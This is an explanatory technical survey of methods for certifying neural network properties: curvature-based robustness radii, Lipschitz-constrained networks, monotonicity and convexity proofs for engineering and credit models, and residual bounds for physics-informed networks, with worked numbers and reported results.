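The prediction can't change while this is positive. Setting it to zero and solving gives the second-order radius,

r = (√(|g|² + 2Km) − |g|)/K.

When m = 1, |g| = 2 and L = 6, the first-order radius, m/L, is 0.167. The second-order radius is 0.366 when K = 4, more than twice as large, but only 0.152 when K = 60, so using the curvature makes the certificate worse in the second case. The two radii are equal when K = 2L(L − |g|)/m, which is 48 here.

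The same information can also prove that an attack exists. If we step directly against the gradient, the margin after a distance r is at most m − |g|r + ½Kr². Once this is negative, the prediction must have changed. Entesari and colleagues call this proof an attack certificate. With K = 1 in the example, the prediction can't change within a radius of 0.449 but must change somewhere within 0.586. With K = 4, the expression never becomes negative, so there is no certificate. A certificate requires 2Km to be no larger than |g|², which is easier to meet when the margin is small, the slope is steep or the curvature is low.

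Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, use curvature to find the exact safe radius in some cases. Let f be the margin and x₀ the input. They look for the x that minimises

½‖x − x₀‖² + ηf(x),

where η is a number they can choose. The first term curves upward at a rate of 1 in every direction, and the second can curve downward at a rate of at most |η|K. If |η| is at most 1/K, the sum is convex, so an optimiser can find its lowest point. Suppose that point happens to lie on the decision boundary, where f is zero. Every boundary point has a value of half its squared distance from x₀, so no boundary point can be closer than the one found. If the lowest point is not on the boundary, the minimum still gives a lower limit on the distance.

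### How many inputs receive a certificate

Singla and Feizi tested their method on the MNIST handwritten digits with a radius of 1.58, enough to turn two pixels from black to white or to change all 784 by 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1. They penalized the curvature bound during training and also trained on the worst perturbations they could find. Networks with two, three and four layers had certified accuracies of 69.79, 57.78 and 53.19 per cent, and ordinary accuracies between 95 and 99 per cent. The best rival method, based on bound propagation, certified 44.96 per cent.

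The deeper networks needed the curvature penalty. For a four-layer network trained without it, the second-order method certified an average radius of 0.0045 over 150 images, while CROWN, which propagates linear bounds, certified 0.195. Training with a small penalty raised the second-order average to 1.05 and CROWN's to 0.41, while standard accuracy fell from 98.39 to 97.41 per cent.

Entesari and colleagues then used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their results use radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. The smallest is equivalent to changing every colour value by about two-thirds of a level on the usual 256-level scale.

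| Network and training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Certified at 0.14 (%) | Certified at 0.28 (%) | Certified at 0.42 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, standard | 79.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Convolutional, Lipschitz-based penalty | 58.57 | 36.25 | 18.36 | 7.37 |
| Convolutional, curvature penalty | 61.15 | 49.53 | 33.36 | 16.95 |
| Fully connected, standard | 61.89 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully connected, Lipschitz-based penalty | 60.63 | 42.73 | 24.75 | 12.6 |
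| Fully connected, curvature penalty | 62.1 | 52.09 | 40.8 | 29.17 |
| Lipschitz constant fixed at 1 | 57.2 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 26.5 |
| Lipschitz constant fixed at 1, curvature penalty | 53.2 | 46.6 | 39.3 | 31.6 |

A zero in this table means that the proven bounds were too loose to certify any image at that radius, not that an attack succeeds on every image. The curvature penalty increased certified accuracy in every case, but its effect on ordinary accuracy varied. The convolutional network lost almost 19 points compared with standard training, while the fully connected network, which was much less accurate to begin with, lost nothing.

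For a network trained in this way, the certified accuracy can be close to the upper limit that attacks place on robust accuracy. Another of their fully connected networks classified 56.19 per cent of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 47.16 per cent at the smallest radius. Attack certificates proved that the prediction could change for 645 of the 10,000 images, so the true robust accuracy was at most 49.74 per cent. An ordinary attack lowered that limit to 48.46 per cent, which is 1.3 points above the certified accuracy.

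Individual radii can be much looser than this suggests. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) compares certified radii with the smallest successful attacks on a network that predicts a number from rotated digits. The attack succeeded in 82 of 100 cases, at a radius that averaged 3.4 times the certified one. In the other 18, it found nothing within the search limit. Where an attack succeeded, the true radius lies between the two, so part of the gap may be due to weak attacks.

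### A refuted flatness certificate

The term |g|r in the second-order formula is easy to omit by mistake when a proof concerns the minimum of a function, where the gradient is zero. In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (September 2026), Opazo showed that a certificate published earlier that year by Walter and colleagues made this mistake. The certificate bounds how much a perturbation can increase the loss, which measures how badly the network does on an example, using only the loss's flatness, meaning its curvature with respect to the last layer's weights. Even if the average gradient over the whole dataset is zero at the end of training, the gradients for individual examples need not be.

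Opazo's counterexample has a single input and three training examples, all at x = 1, two in class 1 and one in class 0. The best possible classifier gives class 1 a probability of 2/3. At this optimum, the gradients of the two class 1 examples cancel the gradient of the class 0 example, so the average gradient is zero although none of the three is. The loss for a class 1 example is log(1 + 2⁻ˣ), which increases by 0.00232 when x moves from 1 to 0.99. The published formula bounds this increase at 0.000011, less than 1/210 of the actual change.

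If the largest acceptable increase in loss is 0.0001, the formula gives a certified radius of 0.0299. Moving from 1 to 0.99 is a perturbation of only 0.01, but it increases the loss by 23 times the acceptable amount, so the certificate is false. The same problem occurs with the earlier values of m = 1, |g| = 2 and K = 4. Leaving out the gradient gives a radius of √(2m/K) = 0.707, but a margin that falls steadily at a rate of 2 reaches zero at 0.5.

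Opazo also gives a corrected bound for the features that enter the last layer. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to those features, a feature perturbation of size r increases the loss by at most |g|r + D²r²/8, where D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. In the counterexample, this bound gives a radius of 0.00043, which is about one-seventieth of the published radius and almost exactly the true value.

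The counterexample has no earlier layers, so its feature is the input itself. Opazo's tests, on five trained networks and 2,048 CIFAR-10 images, instead perturbed only the internal features, moving them in the direction that increases the loss fastest. For perturbations of up to 0.3 per cent of the feature vector's length, the actual increase exceeded the curvature term in all 10,240 network-image pairs. The corrected bound held in every test. It was typically 4 per cent too high at the smallest perturbation, but 38 times too high at 1 per cent of the feature length. To turn the bound into a guarantee about images, we must also divide the radius by a Lipschitz constant for the layers that compute the features.

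### The stability of an aircraft stress model

Most of this research is on classifiers, but engineering models usually predict quantities. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024), a study at Airbus, examined networks that estimate the stresses in an aircraft's structure from the loads on it. Airlines currently schedule structural maintenance using cautious assumptions about the whole fleet. A fast surrogate could estimate each aircraft's fatigue from its own flight history, which would take too long with the full simulation.

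The networks took 216 loads and returned 81 stresses. They had two hidden layers of 165 ReLU neurons and were research prototypes, less mature than the versions Airbus was developing for use. The researchers wanted to verify local stability, one of the properties that Europe's aviation regulator lists for verification. At each test point, all the loads could vary at once, each by up to 5 per cent of its value. Each stress then had to stay within 5 per cent of its original value if that value's magnitude was above 10, or within 1 unit otherwise. A test point failed if any stress could leave its allowed range.

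Before this work, Airbus engineers had tested stability by sampling random points nearby, which is slow and incomplete with 216 inputs. The new procedure had three stages:

1. An attack followed the gradient to look for loads that pushed a stress out of its band. If it succeeded, the point was unstable.
2. For the remaining points, CROWN computed guaranteed limits on the stresses. If all the limits lay inside the bands, the point was stable.
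3. An exact mixed-integer solver decided the rest.

The researchers applied this to 1,000 test points and compared it with using the exact solver alone:

| | Network trained for 2 passes | Network trained for 500 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable, found by attack | 442 | 448 |
| Stable, proved by CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Stable, proved by the exact solver | 4 | 23 |
| Time for the three stages | 16.6 s | 320 s |
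| Time for the exact solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

For the first network, the procedure proved 558 points stable and was 16 times faster than the exact solver. For the second, it was only about three times faster, and the solver spent 307 of the 320 seconds on 23 points. The proofs for the remaining points confirmed that the attack had found every unstable point in both networks.

A network can fail this test even if it has learned the physics well. Suppose the true stress is 30x₁ − 18x₂ and both loads are 1. The stress is 12, so the requirement allows it to change by 0.6. But if the first load rises by 5 per cent and the second falls by 5 per cent, the stress changes by 2.4. Even a perfect model would fail, because the two contributions partly cancel. Ducoffe and colleagues suggest studying whether the requirement should be looser. Checking the simulator at the same points would show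 how many of the 442 failures are errors in the network.

Longer training did not make the networks more stable, and some outputs were much easier to attack than others. Ducoffe (2024) reports in follow-up slides, *Robustness Verification*, that about 40 per cent of the outputs were problematic. The team added perturbed examples to the training data and also tried certified training, which penalises the network when its guaranteed output limits leave the allowed band. For five of the most difficult outputs, separate networks with certified training reduced the attacks' success rate by 5 to 10 per cent compared with the earlier models.

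### Networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant

We can build a network whose Lipschitz constant can't exceed a chosen value, instead of measuring the constant after training. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. ReLU and most other activations meet this condition. A simple way to make the weight matrices meet it is to divide each one by its norm.

A layer divided by its norm can still shrink vectors in some directions. After many layers, the network may be much flatter than its limit allows, which leaves small margins and therefore small certified radii. Designers prefer orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. The Cayley transform, (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), can produce such matrices from any matrix A whose transpose is −A. If A has rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), the result has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), a rotation by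 53 degrees. Training can adjust A freely within this constraint, and the layer stays orthogonal.

Such methods add a lot of computation to training. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) point out that more accurate constraints on the whole network also require a lot of computation, because they rely on large semidefinite programs. Their method reduces the computation by replacing the single large constraint with smaller ones for each layer, projected at random onto fewer dimensions.

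The main alternative for large classifiers is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote of the network's outputs. It works with any network, but each prediction requires many runs, and the guarantee holds only with a stated probability. A network with a fixed Lipschitz constant needs one run, and its guarantee is certain.

These guarantees come with lower accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 results above, the network with its constant fixed at 1 classified 57.2 per cent of images correctly, compared with 79.95 per cent for the standard convolutional network. The two networks have different designs, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference, but large unconstrained networks exceed 95 per cent on this dataset.

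Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) write in *LipNeXt* that earlier Lipschitz-constrained networks often could not fit the training data of the 100-class image dataset CIFAR-100, and performed far worse on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Most had no more than 32 million weights, and making them larger soon stopped helping. LipNeXt keeps its matrices orthogonal by multiplying them by a small rotation at each training step. Because the steps are small, a few terms of a series approximate the rotation accurately enough, and a full correction once per pass through the data removes the accumulated error.

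LipNeXt also has to combine information from different parts of an image. Transformers do this with attention, whose Lipschitz constant is hard to control. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution acting on one channel at a time preserves all lengths only if it has a single non-zero weight of 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and perhaps change its sign. They therefore use shifts. This allowed them to train networks with one to two billion weights, which improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1 by up to 8 per cent over earlier Lipschitz-constrained networks. The gains had not levelled off at the largest sizes they tried.

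### Is the loss of accuracy inherent?

Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant to 1 doesn't by itself restrict how the network can divide inputs into classes. If a classifier's scores have a constant of 100, dividing them all by 100 lowers the constant to 1 without changing the winning class for any input. The certified radii also stay the same, because the margins shrink by the same factor as the constant.

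The limit does affect training. Suppose two images from different classes are 0.5 apart and the network has a single score, positive for one class and negative for the other. With a constant of 1, the best scores it can give the pair are +0.25 and −0.25. The usual training loss is 0.58 for each image, barely better than the 0.69 for a coin toss. The network can reduce its total loss by misclassifying such difficult pairs and giving larger margins to easy images. If we multiply the scores by 20 before computing the loss, the loss for each image in the pair falls to 0.007, and it becomes worthwhile to classify them correctly.

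Researchers call this multiplier, or its inverse, the temperature. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses it to choose between accuracy and robustness in networks that label every pixel of an image. *LiST* treats it as part of the Lipschitz constant, because dividing the scores by a temperature τ multiplies the constant by 1/τ. On this view, much of the reported loss comes from training for large margins rather than fixing the constant.

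A stronger claim is that accuracy and robustness don't conflict when the classes are far enough apart. If every example of class A is at least 2r from every example of class B, the score ½(distance to the nearest B − distance to the nearest A) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and classifies every example correctly with a certified radius of at least r. But this score only compares an input with stored examples, and comparing pixels directly works poorly for new photographs. So a robust and accurate classifier exists for the known examples, but this doesn't guarantee that training can find one that also works on new images. If the classes are closer than 2r, some loss of accuracy or robustness is unavoidable.

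Too little curvature may also reduce accuracy under attack. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the sharpness of the activation function while training image networks on adversarial examples. Accuracy under attack was highest when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10; for tanh, that derivative is 0.77. They attribute the lower accuracy below this range to networks being too inflexible. They trained only one network per setting and certified none of them, and the curvature of a whole network also depends on its weights. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about lowering curvature only to enlarge the certificates.

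LipNeXt's results suggest that some of the accuracy loss in earlier networks came from their small size and computationally demanding training, since a larger network under the same constraint did better. The results don't show how much loss would remain with unlimited size and data. The loss also depends on the radius. A radius of zero imposes no robustness requirement, so it gives no reason for accuracy to fall. If the radius is larger than half the distance between two classes, no classifier can be both accurate and robust on the closest images from those classes.

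## How can a network be proved to rise or fall with an input, as it should?

A Lipschitz bound limits how far an output can move, but not in which direction. Many models have to respond in a known direction. For example, an aircraft's predicted braking distance should never get shorter when a brake deteriorates. Vidot, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs*, measured how much of the input space contains points where a network breaks this rule.

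### Braking distance with worsening brakes

Engineers already have physics-based models of braking, but these need too much memory and computing time to run on board. Airbus (2022) lists braking distance among the calculations for which it needs a surrogate, and points out that overestimates and underestimates have different consequences. An overestimate may cause a needless warning, while an underestimate can leave the aircraft without enough runway.

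Suppose the true stopping distance is 1,500 metres with normal brakes and 1,520 metres with one impaired brake. A surrogate with an error of 15 metres, or 1 per cent, could predict 1,515 metres in the first case and 1,505 in the second. If 1,510 metres of runway remain, it gives a warning when the aircraft can stop and no warning when it can't. In general, errors of up to ε can reverse any true difference smaller than 2ε, so a small average error doesn't rule out predictions that change in the wrong direction.

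The network in the study has 15 inputs and two hidden layers of 30 and 29 ReLU neurons. Ten inputs describe the four brakes. Each brake is in one of five modes, which from best to worst are normal, altered, emergency, burst and released. For each mode, one input is the number of brakes in that mode and another is the difference in that number between the left and right sides. These inputs distinguish 15 combinations of modes per side and 225 in all. One combination is worse than another if no brake is in a better mode and at least one is in a worse mode. The rule applies to 10,800 such pairs.

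The sign of a single partial derivative can't express this rule. When a brake goes from normal to altered, the number of normal brakes falls by 1, the number of altered brakes rises by 1, and the left-right differences change too. Changing one count alone would describe an aircraft with three or five brakes instead of four. Even if the network satisfies the rule at every whole number of brakes, its gradient might also have the wrong sign at fractional numbers, which never occur.

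Vidot and colleagues therefore compare predictions instead of slopes. They put two copies of the network into one mixed-integer program, with a binary variable for each ReLU as in the exact Lipschitz calculation. Both copies receive the same values for the other five inputs, but the second has worse brakes. The program covers one cell at a time, which is a pair of brake states combined with a range of the other inputs. A solver then checks up to two things:

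1. Can the second prediction be shorter than the first, by more than a small tolerance, anywhere in the cell? If not, the rule holds throughout the cell.
2. If it can, is the second prediction at least as long as the first anywhere in the cell? If not, the rule fails throughout the cell.

If the answer is yes both times, the cell is mixed, and the procedure cuts it into smaller ones. The "Non-Monotonic Space Coverage" is the proportion of the space where the network breaks the rule. The share of the space in cells where the rule fails throughout is a lower bound on this proportion, and adding the mixed cells gives an upper bound. Vidot's (2022) example in *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* starts with one mixed cell, so the bounds are 0 and 100 per cent. Cutting it into four gives three failing cells and one mixed one, which raises the lower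 bound to 75 per cent. Cutting the mixed cell into four gives one failing cell, two mixed cells and one where the rule holds, so the bounds become 81.25 and 93.75 per cent.

For the braking network, five rounds gave these results:

| Round | Cells in the full grid | Lower bound (%) | Upper bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,800 | 0.03 | 11.57 |
| 2 | 259,200 | 0.45 | 4.11 |
| 3 | 6,480,000 | 1.12 | 1.95 |
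| 4 | 25,920,000 | 1.29 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 103,680,000 | 1.39 | 1.61 |

The second round separated the values of the three remaining discrete inputs, and the later rounds divided the ranges of the two continuous inputs. Because the solver re-examined only pieces of mixed cells, the whole analysis took less than ten hours on a laptop.

### Proving the rule after training

To prove that a network never falls as a continuous input rises, it is enough to prove that its slope is never negative. Liu and colleagues find the lowest slope of a ReLU network with a mixed-integer program. For example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2, rises to 1 and then stays level. If z₁ and z₂ are 1 when the first and second neurons are active and 0 otherwise, the slope is z₁ − z₂. Treating the two variables as independent would allow a slope of −1. But the second neuron is active only when x is at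 least 1, and then the first is active too. The program's constraints rule out the case where only the second is active, so the lowest slope it finds is 0, which proves that f never falls.

The solver can stop as soon as its proven lower limit on the slope reaches zero. If the network fails, Liu and colleagues multiply the weight of the training penalty by ten, retrain the network and check it again. The penalty is computed at 1,024 new random points at each training step. It also applies to slightly positive slopes, so that the network passes with a small margin.

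For deeper networks, the number of binary variables soon becomes too large. Liu and colleagues divide such a network into pairs of layers and prove that each pair is monotone, which makes the whole network monotone. A network can rise overall even if two of its parts fall, so they also apply the penalty to each pair during training. This excludes some monotone networks, but checking single layers would exclude many more, because every weight would need the right sign.

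This method can certify that a network is monotone even when the signs of its weights are not enough to prove it. A path from an input to the output contributes negatively to the slope if the product of its weights is negative. In four networks that the method certified, between 28 and 43 per cent of the paths were negative.

Smooth networks need another method, such as the LipVor algorithm of Polo-Molina and colleagues, which uses a bound on curvature to prove that a slope found to be positive at one point is also positive throughout a ball around it. They tested it on a rod whose two ends get steadily hotter, so the temperature never falls anywhere along it. They split 30 noisy measurements into training, validation and test sets, and trained a network with ten tanh neurons to predict the temperature. The network explained 99.4 per cent of the variation in the test data, but it predicted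 that the area around the middle of the rod would cool early on.

LipVor found the first point where the slope was too low after 22 steps. After 700 steps, it had found 36 such points and certified 66.2 per cent of the region. The researchers retrained the network with a penalty at these points, and LipVor then certified the whole region in 581 steps. The average test error fell slightly, from 0.0166 to 0.0158. The researchers chose this case because it was difficult, and networks trained on most of their other datasets passed without retraining.

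The failure occurred in the middle of the rod, where the true slope is closest to zero because heat from the ends has not yet arrived. At the start the true slope there is exactly zero, and a ball around a point with zero slope has zero radius, so LipVor couldn't certify even the exact solution. It can only certify a network that predicts the middle will warm slightly too early.

### Building the rule in

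If all of a network's weights are non-negative, its output can't fall as an input rises, because no layer turns an increase into a decrease. If this must hold for only some inputs, only the weights on paths from those inputs need to be non-negative. No verification is necessary, but with ReLUs the network is always convex in those inputs, so it can't represent a response that rises and then levels off, such as the smaller of x and 1.

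*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) avoids this problem simply by making the weights non-positive instead of non-negative. Two layers of non-positive weights reverse the direction twice, so the output still rises with the input. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals the smaller of x and 1, and both of its weights are −1. The paper proves that four such layers can approximate any monotone function, using ReLU or any other monotone activation that levels off on at least one side.

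Min-max networks are an older solution. They compute groups of planes that never slope downward, take the lowest value in each group, and output the highest of those values. For example, a single group containing the planes x and 1 gives the smaller of x and 1. Min-max networks can approximate any monotone function, but Liu and colleagues write that they don't work well in practice. A single plane determines the output at most inputs, so each training example usually adjusts only one plane. Smooth min-max networks blend the planes so that each example adjusts more than one.

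A Lipschitz bound also makes monotonicity easy to guarantee. If g has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, then

f(x) = g(x) + L(x₁ + … + xₘ)

never falls as any of the first m inputs rises, because the slope of g is at least −L and the added term contributes L. The slope of f in each of these inputs is therefore between 0 and 2L. This design can have negative weights, but L must be large enough for the steepest response in the data. If L is 2 and the true slope reaches 10, the network can't follow it. Polo-Molina and colleagues object that the designer has to know the right constant in advance and that deep networks need heavy rescaling of their weights to meet it.

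### Accuracy and proof cost

Liu and colleagues compared their method with built-in designs on four datasets. The first three columns below show percentages of correct predictions, and the last shows root-mean-square error, for which lower is better. A lattice network interpolates between the entries of learned tables, and boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

| Method | Reoffending (COMPAS) | Loan default | Chest X-rays | Blog comments |
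|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights | 67.3 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 0.168 |
| Min-max network | 67.8 | 64.9 | 64.3 | 0.163 |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9 | 65.1 | 65.4 | 0.161 |
| Monotone boosted trees | 68.5 | 63.7 | 64.4 | 0.176 |
| Proved after training | 68.8 | 65.2 | 66.3 | 0.158 |

Proving monotonicity after training gave the best results on all four datasets, but several of the differences are no larger than the variation between training runs, and each figure averages only three runs. Newer, flexible designs with monotonicity built in no longer seem to be less accurate, though differences in data preparation make comparisons between papers rough. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) reports 69.6 per cent on COMPAS for its own design and 69.5 for smooth min-max networks, and both score about 65.5 per cent on loan default and 0.154 on blog comments. Networks that rely on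 plain non-negative weights are still less accurate, and *Learning Monotonic Probabilities with a Generative Cost Model* (2025) found them inadequate on most of its six datasets.

Designs that guarantee the correct rise or fall need no proof for each new network. Liu and colleagues' check took less than four seconds for a network with 100 neurons in its first layer, on a machine with 48 processor cores, but they consider an exact answer impractical with about 1,000 binary variables. LipVor needed 423 steps to check a network that rates job applicants from four test scores, but the computation it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

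*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) showed that checking monotonicity for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, and Wurm (2026) also shows this in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can rule out violations in reasonable time for every network. The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logical formula, so that its output f(x) reaches 1 for some x if the formula has a solution and is zero everywhere otherwise. If we add an input y between 0 and 1 and compute ReLU(f(x) − y), the result falls as y rises for some x if the formula has a solution, and otherwise stays at zero. A test for monotonicity would therefore also determine whether the formula has a solution.

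Credit scoring already relies on monotonicity constraints, though they can reduce predictive performance. EU law requires banks' internal risk models to give plausible and intuitive estimates, and Polo-Molina and colleagues argue that a model would fail this requirement if it lowered an applicant's chances because of a better credit history. According to *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026), boosted trees with monotone constraints are the de facto standard in the field. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) found that the constraints lowered such trees' AUC, the usual score for how well a model ranks defaulters above other borrowers, by 0.6 to 0.9 per cent on average. The loss was 2.4 per cent on a dataset of Polish bankruptcies, but only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent on the largest datasets.

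### Convexity

A smooth function of one input is convex if its slope never falls, so proving convexity means showing that the second derivative, rather than the first, is never negative. The tanh network in the worked example rises throughout its interval but isn't convex.

The price of a call option must satisfy both conditions. A call option gives its owner the right to buy an asset on a set date at a fixed price, the strike k. If the asset is then worth S, the option pays max(S − k, 0), which falls as k rises and is convex in k. The option's price C(k) must therefore have both properties. The second derivative of C is the probability density of the asset's future price, discounted for interest, so a negative value would imply a negative probability.

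Suppose a network prices call options with strikes of 90, 100 and 110 at 15, 11 and 6. The prices fall as the strike rises, as they should, but they aren't convex. A trader who buys the first and third options and sells two of the second receives 22 − 15 − 6 = 1 at the start. The combination never loses money afterwards, and it pays 10 if the asset ends at 100. Lowering the middle price by 0.5 removes the initial profit, so an error of less than 5 per cent in one price is enough to create it.

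LipVor could in principle certify convexity in one input by checking that the second derivative is positive at enough points, given a limit on the third derivative. Polo-Molina and colleagues suggest this use but test only monotonicity. The check is much simpler for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, because the slope changes only at the creases. At neuron i's crease, the slope jumps up if the output weight aᵢ is positive and down if aᵢ is negative. If no two creases coincide, the network is convex exactly when aᵢ is non-negative for every crease inside the region.

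Input-convex networks are convex by design because their activations are convex and never decrease, and every weight after the first layer is non-negative. The first layer's weights can have either sign, so the output can rise or fall with the input. For option prices, a suitable form is Σ aᵢ softplus(bᵢ − wᵢk) with every aᵢ and wᵢ non-negative, which is convex in k and never rises as k increases.

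Engineers also use input-convex networks for the energy stored in a deformed material. When a bar stretches, the slope of this energy is the force and the curvature is the stiffness, so convexity ensures that stretching the bar further never reduces the force. In three dimensions, full convexity is physically wrong. A block stores no energy when it is left in place or rotated by 180 degrees. The average of these two positions squashes the block onto the axis of rotation, and a convex energy would imply that this stores no energy either. Modellers therefore use a weaker condition called polyconvexity, which requires the energy to be convex in a longer list of inputs that includes changes of area and volume.

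### Size, location and false rules

A monotone network can still be badly wrong. A surrogate that always predicts half the true braking distance passes every monotonicity test, and so does one that predicts 1,500 metres whatever the state of the brakes. Safety also requires that the surrogate never predict a shorter distance than the reference model does.

Monotonicity can make that second requirement easier to prove. Suppose the reference g and the surrogate f both rise with speed. Between speeds a and b, g is at most g(b) and f is at least f(a), so if f(a) ≥ g(b), the surrogate never underestimates in that interval. An aircraft slowing at 3 metres per second squared needs 600 metres to stop from 60 metres per second and 641 metres from 62. To pass the check between those speeds, the surrogate must predict at least 641 metres at 60 metres per second, 41 more than the aircraft needs. With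 intervals of 0.2 metres per second, the excess is only 4 metres. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) also replaces a search over a whole region with finitely many checks. It does so for monotone barrier functions, which prove that a system stays out of unsafe states.

The 1.39 to 1.61 per cent found for the braking network is a share of cells, not of landings. Every pair of brake states counts equally, although four normal brakes are far more common than four burst ones. The violations could lie in conditions that almost never occur, or at the high speeds and weights where an aircraft is most likely to run off the runway. The list of failing cells is therefore more useful than the percentage. Vidot suggests a system could switch to a conventional calculation inside those cells.

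The percentage also doesn't measure how large the violations are. If the predicted distance falls by d when it should have risen, at least one of the two predictions is wrong by d/2 or more. A violation of 1 metre may not matter, but a violation of 200 metres means that at least one prediction is wrong by 100 metres or more. Vidot leaves measuring this to future work.

The monotonicity rule may be false. Liu and colleagues expect monotonicity to improve accuracy only if it matches the underlying truth. Correlated inputs can mislead the person who chooses the rule. Suppose default risk is 2 × debt − 3 × income, and debt and income are always equal in the available data. Risk then falls by 1 for each unit of debt, so debt appears to lower risk, although it raises risk by 2 per unit when income is held fixed. A network required to fall with debt will give the wrong direction for a borrower who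 takes on more debt without earning more, even if the network is proved monotonic.

Physical relationships can also reverse. A wing's lift increases with its angle to the airflow until the wing stalls, and water gets denser as it warms from 0 to 4 °C, then less dense as it warms further. If the true response falls by d as the input rises within a region, any network whose output never falls there has an error of at least d/2 somewhere in the region. The monotonicity requirement must therefore end at the turning point, which the designer has to know before training or certifying a monotone network.

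## How is a network's fit to a physical equation certified across its whole domain?

Monotonicity constrains one derivative of a network at a time. A physical equation links several derivatives, which have to balance at every position and time. Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow, is a common test case:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x − ν ∂²u/∂x² = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at position x and time t, and ν is the fluid's viscosity. The velocity profile steepens as fast fluid catches up with slower fluid ahead of it, while viscosity smooths the profile.

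A physics-informed neural network (PINN) takes x and t as inputs and returns an estimate of u. Its residual is what remains when we put that estimate into the left side of the equation,

r = u_t + u u_x − ν u_xx,

where the subscripts mean derivatives. For the exact solution, r is zero everywhere. For a network, u_t and u_x are the two entries of the input gradient, and u_xx is an entry of the Hessian. To limit r over a whole region, we therefore need guaranteed limits on the network's output, slopes and curvature there. Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, introduced a method for computing them, called ∂-CROWN.

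### Small residuals at sampled points

In slides on the same work, Eiras (2024) writes the training loss of a PINN as three sums of squared errors: the errors at points at the starting time, the errors at points on the boundary, and the residuals at points inside the domain. Training can make all three sums small while the residual stays large between the points.

Eiras and colleagues tested a published PINN for the diffusion–sorption equation, which describes how a contaminant spreads through groundwater while the surrounding soil takes up some of it. The PINN's maximum squared residual was 0.0011 over 10,000 random points, but 21.09 over a million.

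A small region of large residuals is enough to explain such a jump. If the region fills one part in 100,000 of the domain, 10,000 random points will all miss it about 90 per cent of the time. A million points will all miss it less than once in 20,000 attempts, but they would usually miss a region a thousand times smaller.

A finished network still needs to be checked, even when there are theorems about its training. Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in Numerics*, point out that a proof that an accurate network exists doesn't show that training will find it. For some basic optimisation problems whose data we know only approximately, as in all floating-point computation, no deterministic algorithm can get closer to the best answer than a certain threshold, and no randomised algorithm can do so with probability above one half. Haugen and colleagues argue that training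 networks faces the same limit, which leaves proofs about the trained network as the general option.

### Three conditions on a PINN

Eiras and colleagues call a PINN correct if it meets three conditions, each with its own tolerance. In their Burgers problem, x runs from −1 to 1 and t from 0 to 1. The fluid starts with velocity −sin(πx), it is always at rest at both ends, and ν is 0.01/π. The conditions are then:

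1. Initial error: |u(x, 0) + sin(πx)|² ≤ δ₀ for every x.
2. Boundary error: |u(−1, t)|² ≤ δ_b and |u(1, t)|² ≤ δ_b for every t.
3. Residual: |r(x, t)|² ≤ ε for every x and t.

A network that always returns zero has no residual or boundary error, but its initial error reaches 1. A network that returns −sin(πx) at all times has no initial or boundary error, but it describes a flow that never changes, and its residual reaches about 1.6. Neither is close to the solution, so we must check all three conditions. Even together, these checks limit only how far the network breaks the equations. Limiting the error in u takes a further argument.

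CROWN's linear bounds can already handle the initial condition, because it involves only the network's output. Boundary conditions can also involve the output's gradient, as in the diffusion–sorption problem, where one condition links the concentration at one end to its gradient there.

### How ∂-CROWN bounds the residual

∂-CROWN works on each box of positions and times separately. It first uses CROWN to bound every neuron's input above and below by linear functions of x and t. It then uses the chain rule to bound the slopes and curvatures layer by layer.

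The first and second derivatives of tanh are curves, so ∂-CROWN encloses each between two straight lines over the range of inputs the neuron can receive. The chain rule and the term u u_x in Burgers' equation both multiply uncertain quantities, so the method encloses these products between planes, using McCormick envelopes.

Suppose that u lies between 0.4 and 0.6 in some box, and u_x between −2 and −1. Then u − 0.4 and u_x + 2 are both at least zero, and so is their product. Multiplying out gives

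u u_x ≥ −2u + 0.4u_x + 0.8.

In the same way, (u − 0.4)(−1 − u_x) ≥ 0 gives u u_x ≤ −u + 0.4u_x + 0.4. These two planes are at most 0.2 apart, whereas interval arithmetic bounds the product between −1.2 and −0.4, a gap of 0.8. Halving the ranges of u and u_x shrinks the gap between the planes to a quarter, but the gap between the interval bounds only to a half.

Planes also preserve cancellation between terms, which matters because near the exact solution, u_t is large and positive where u u_x is large and negative.

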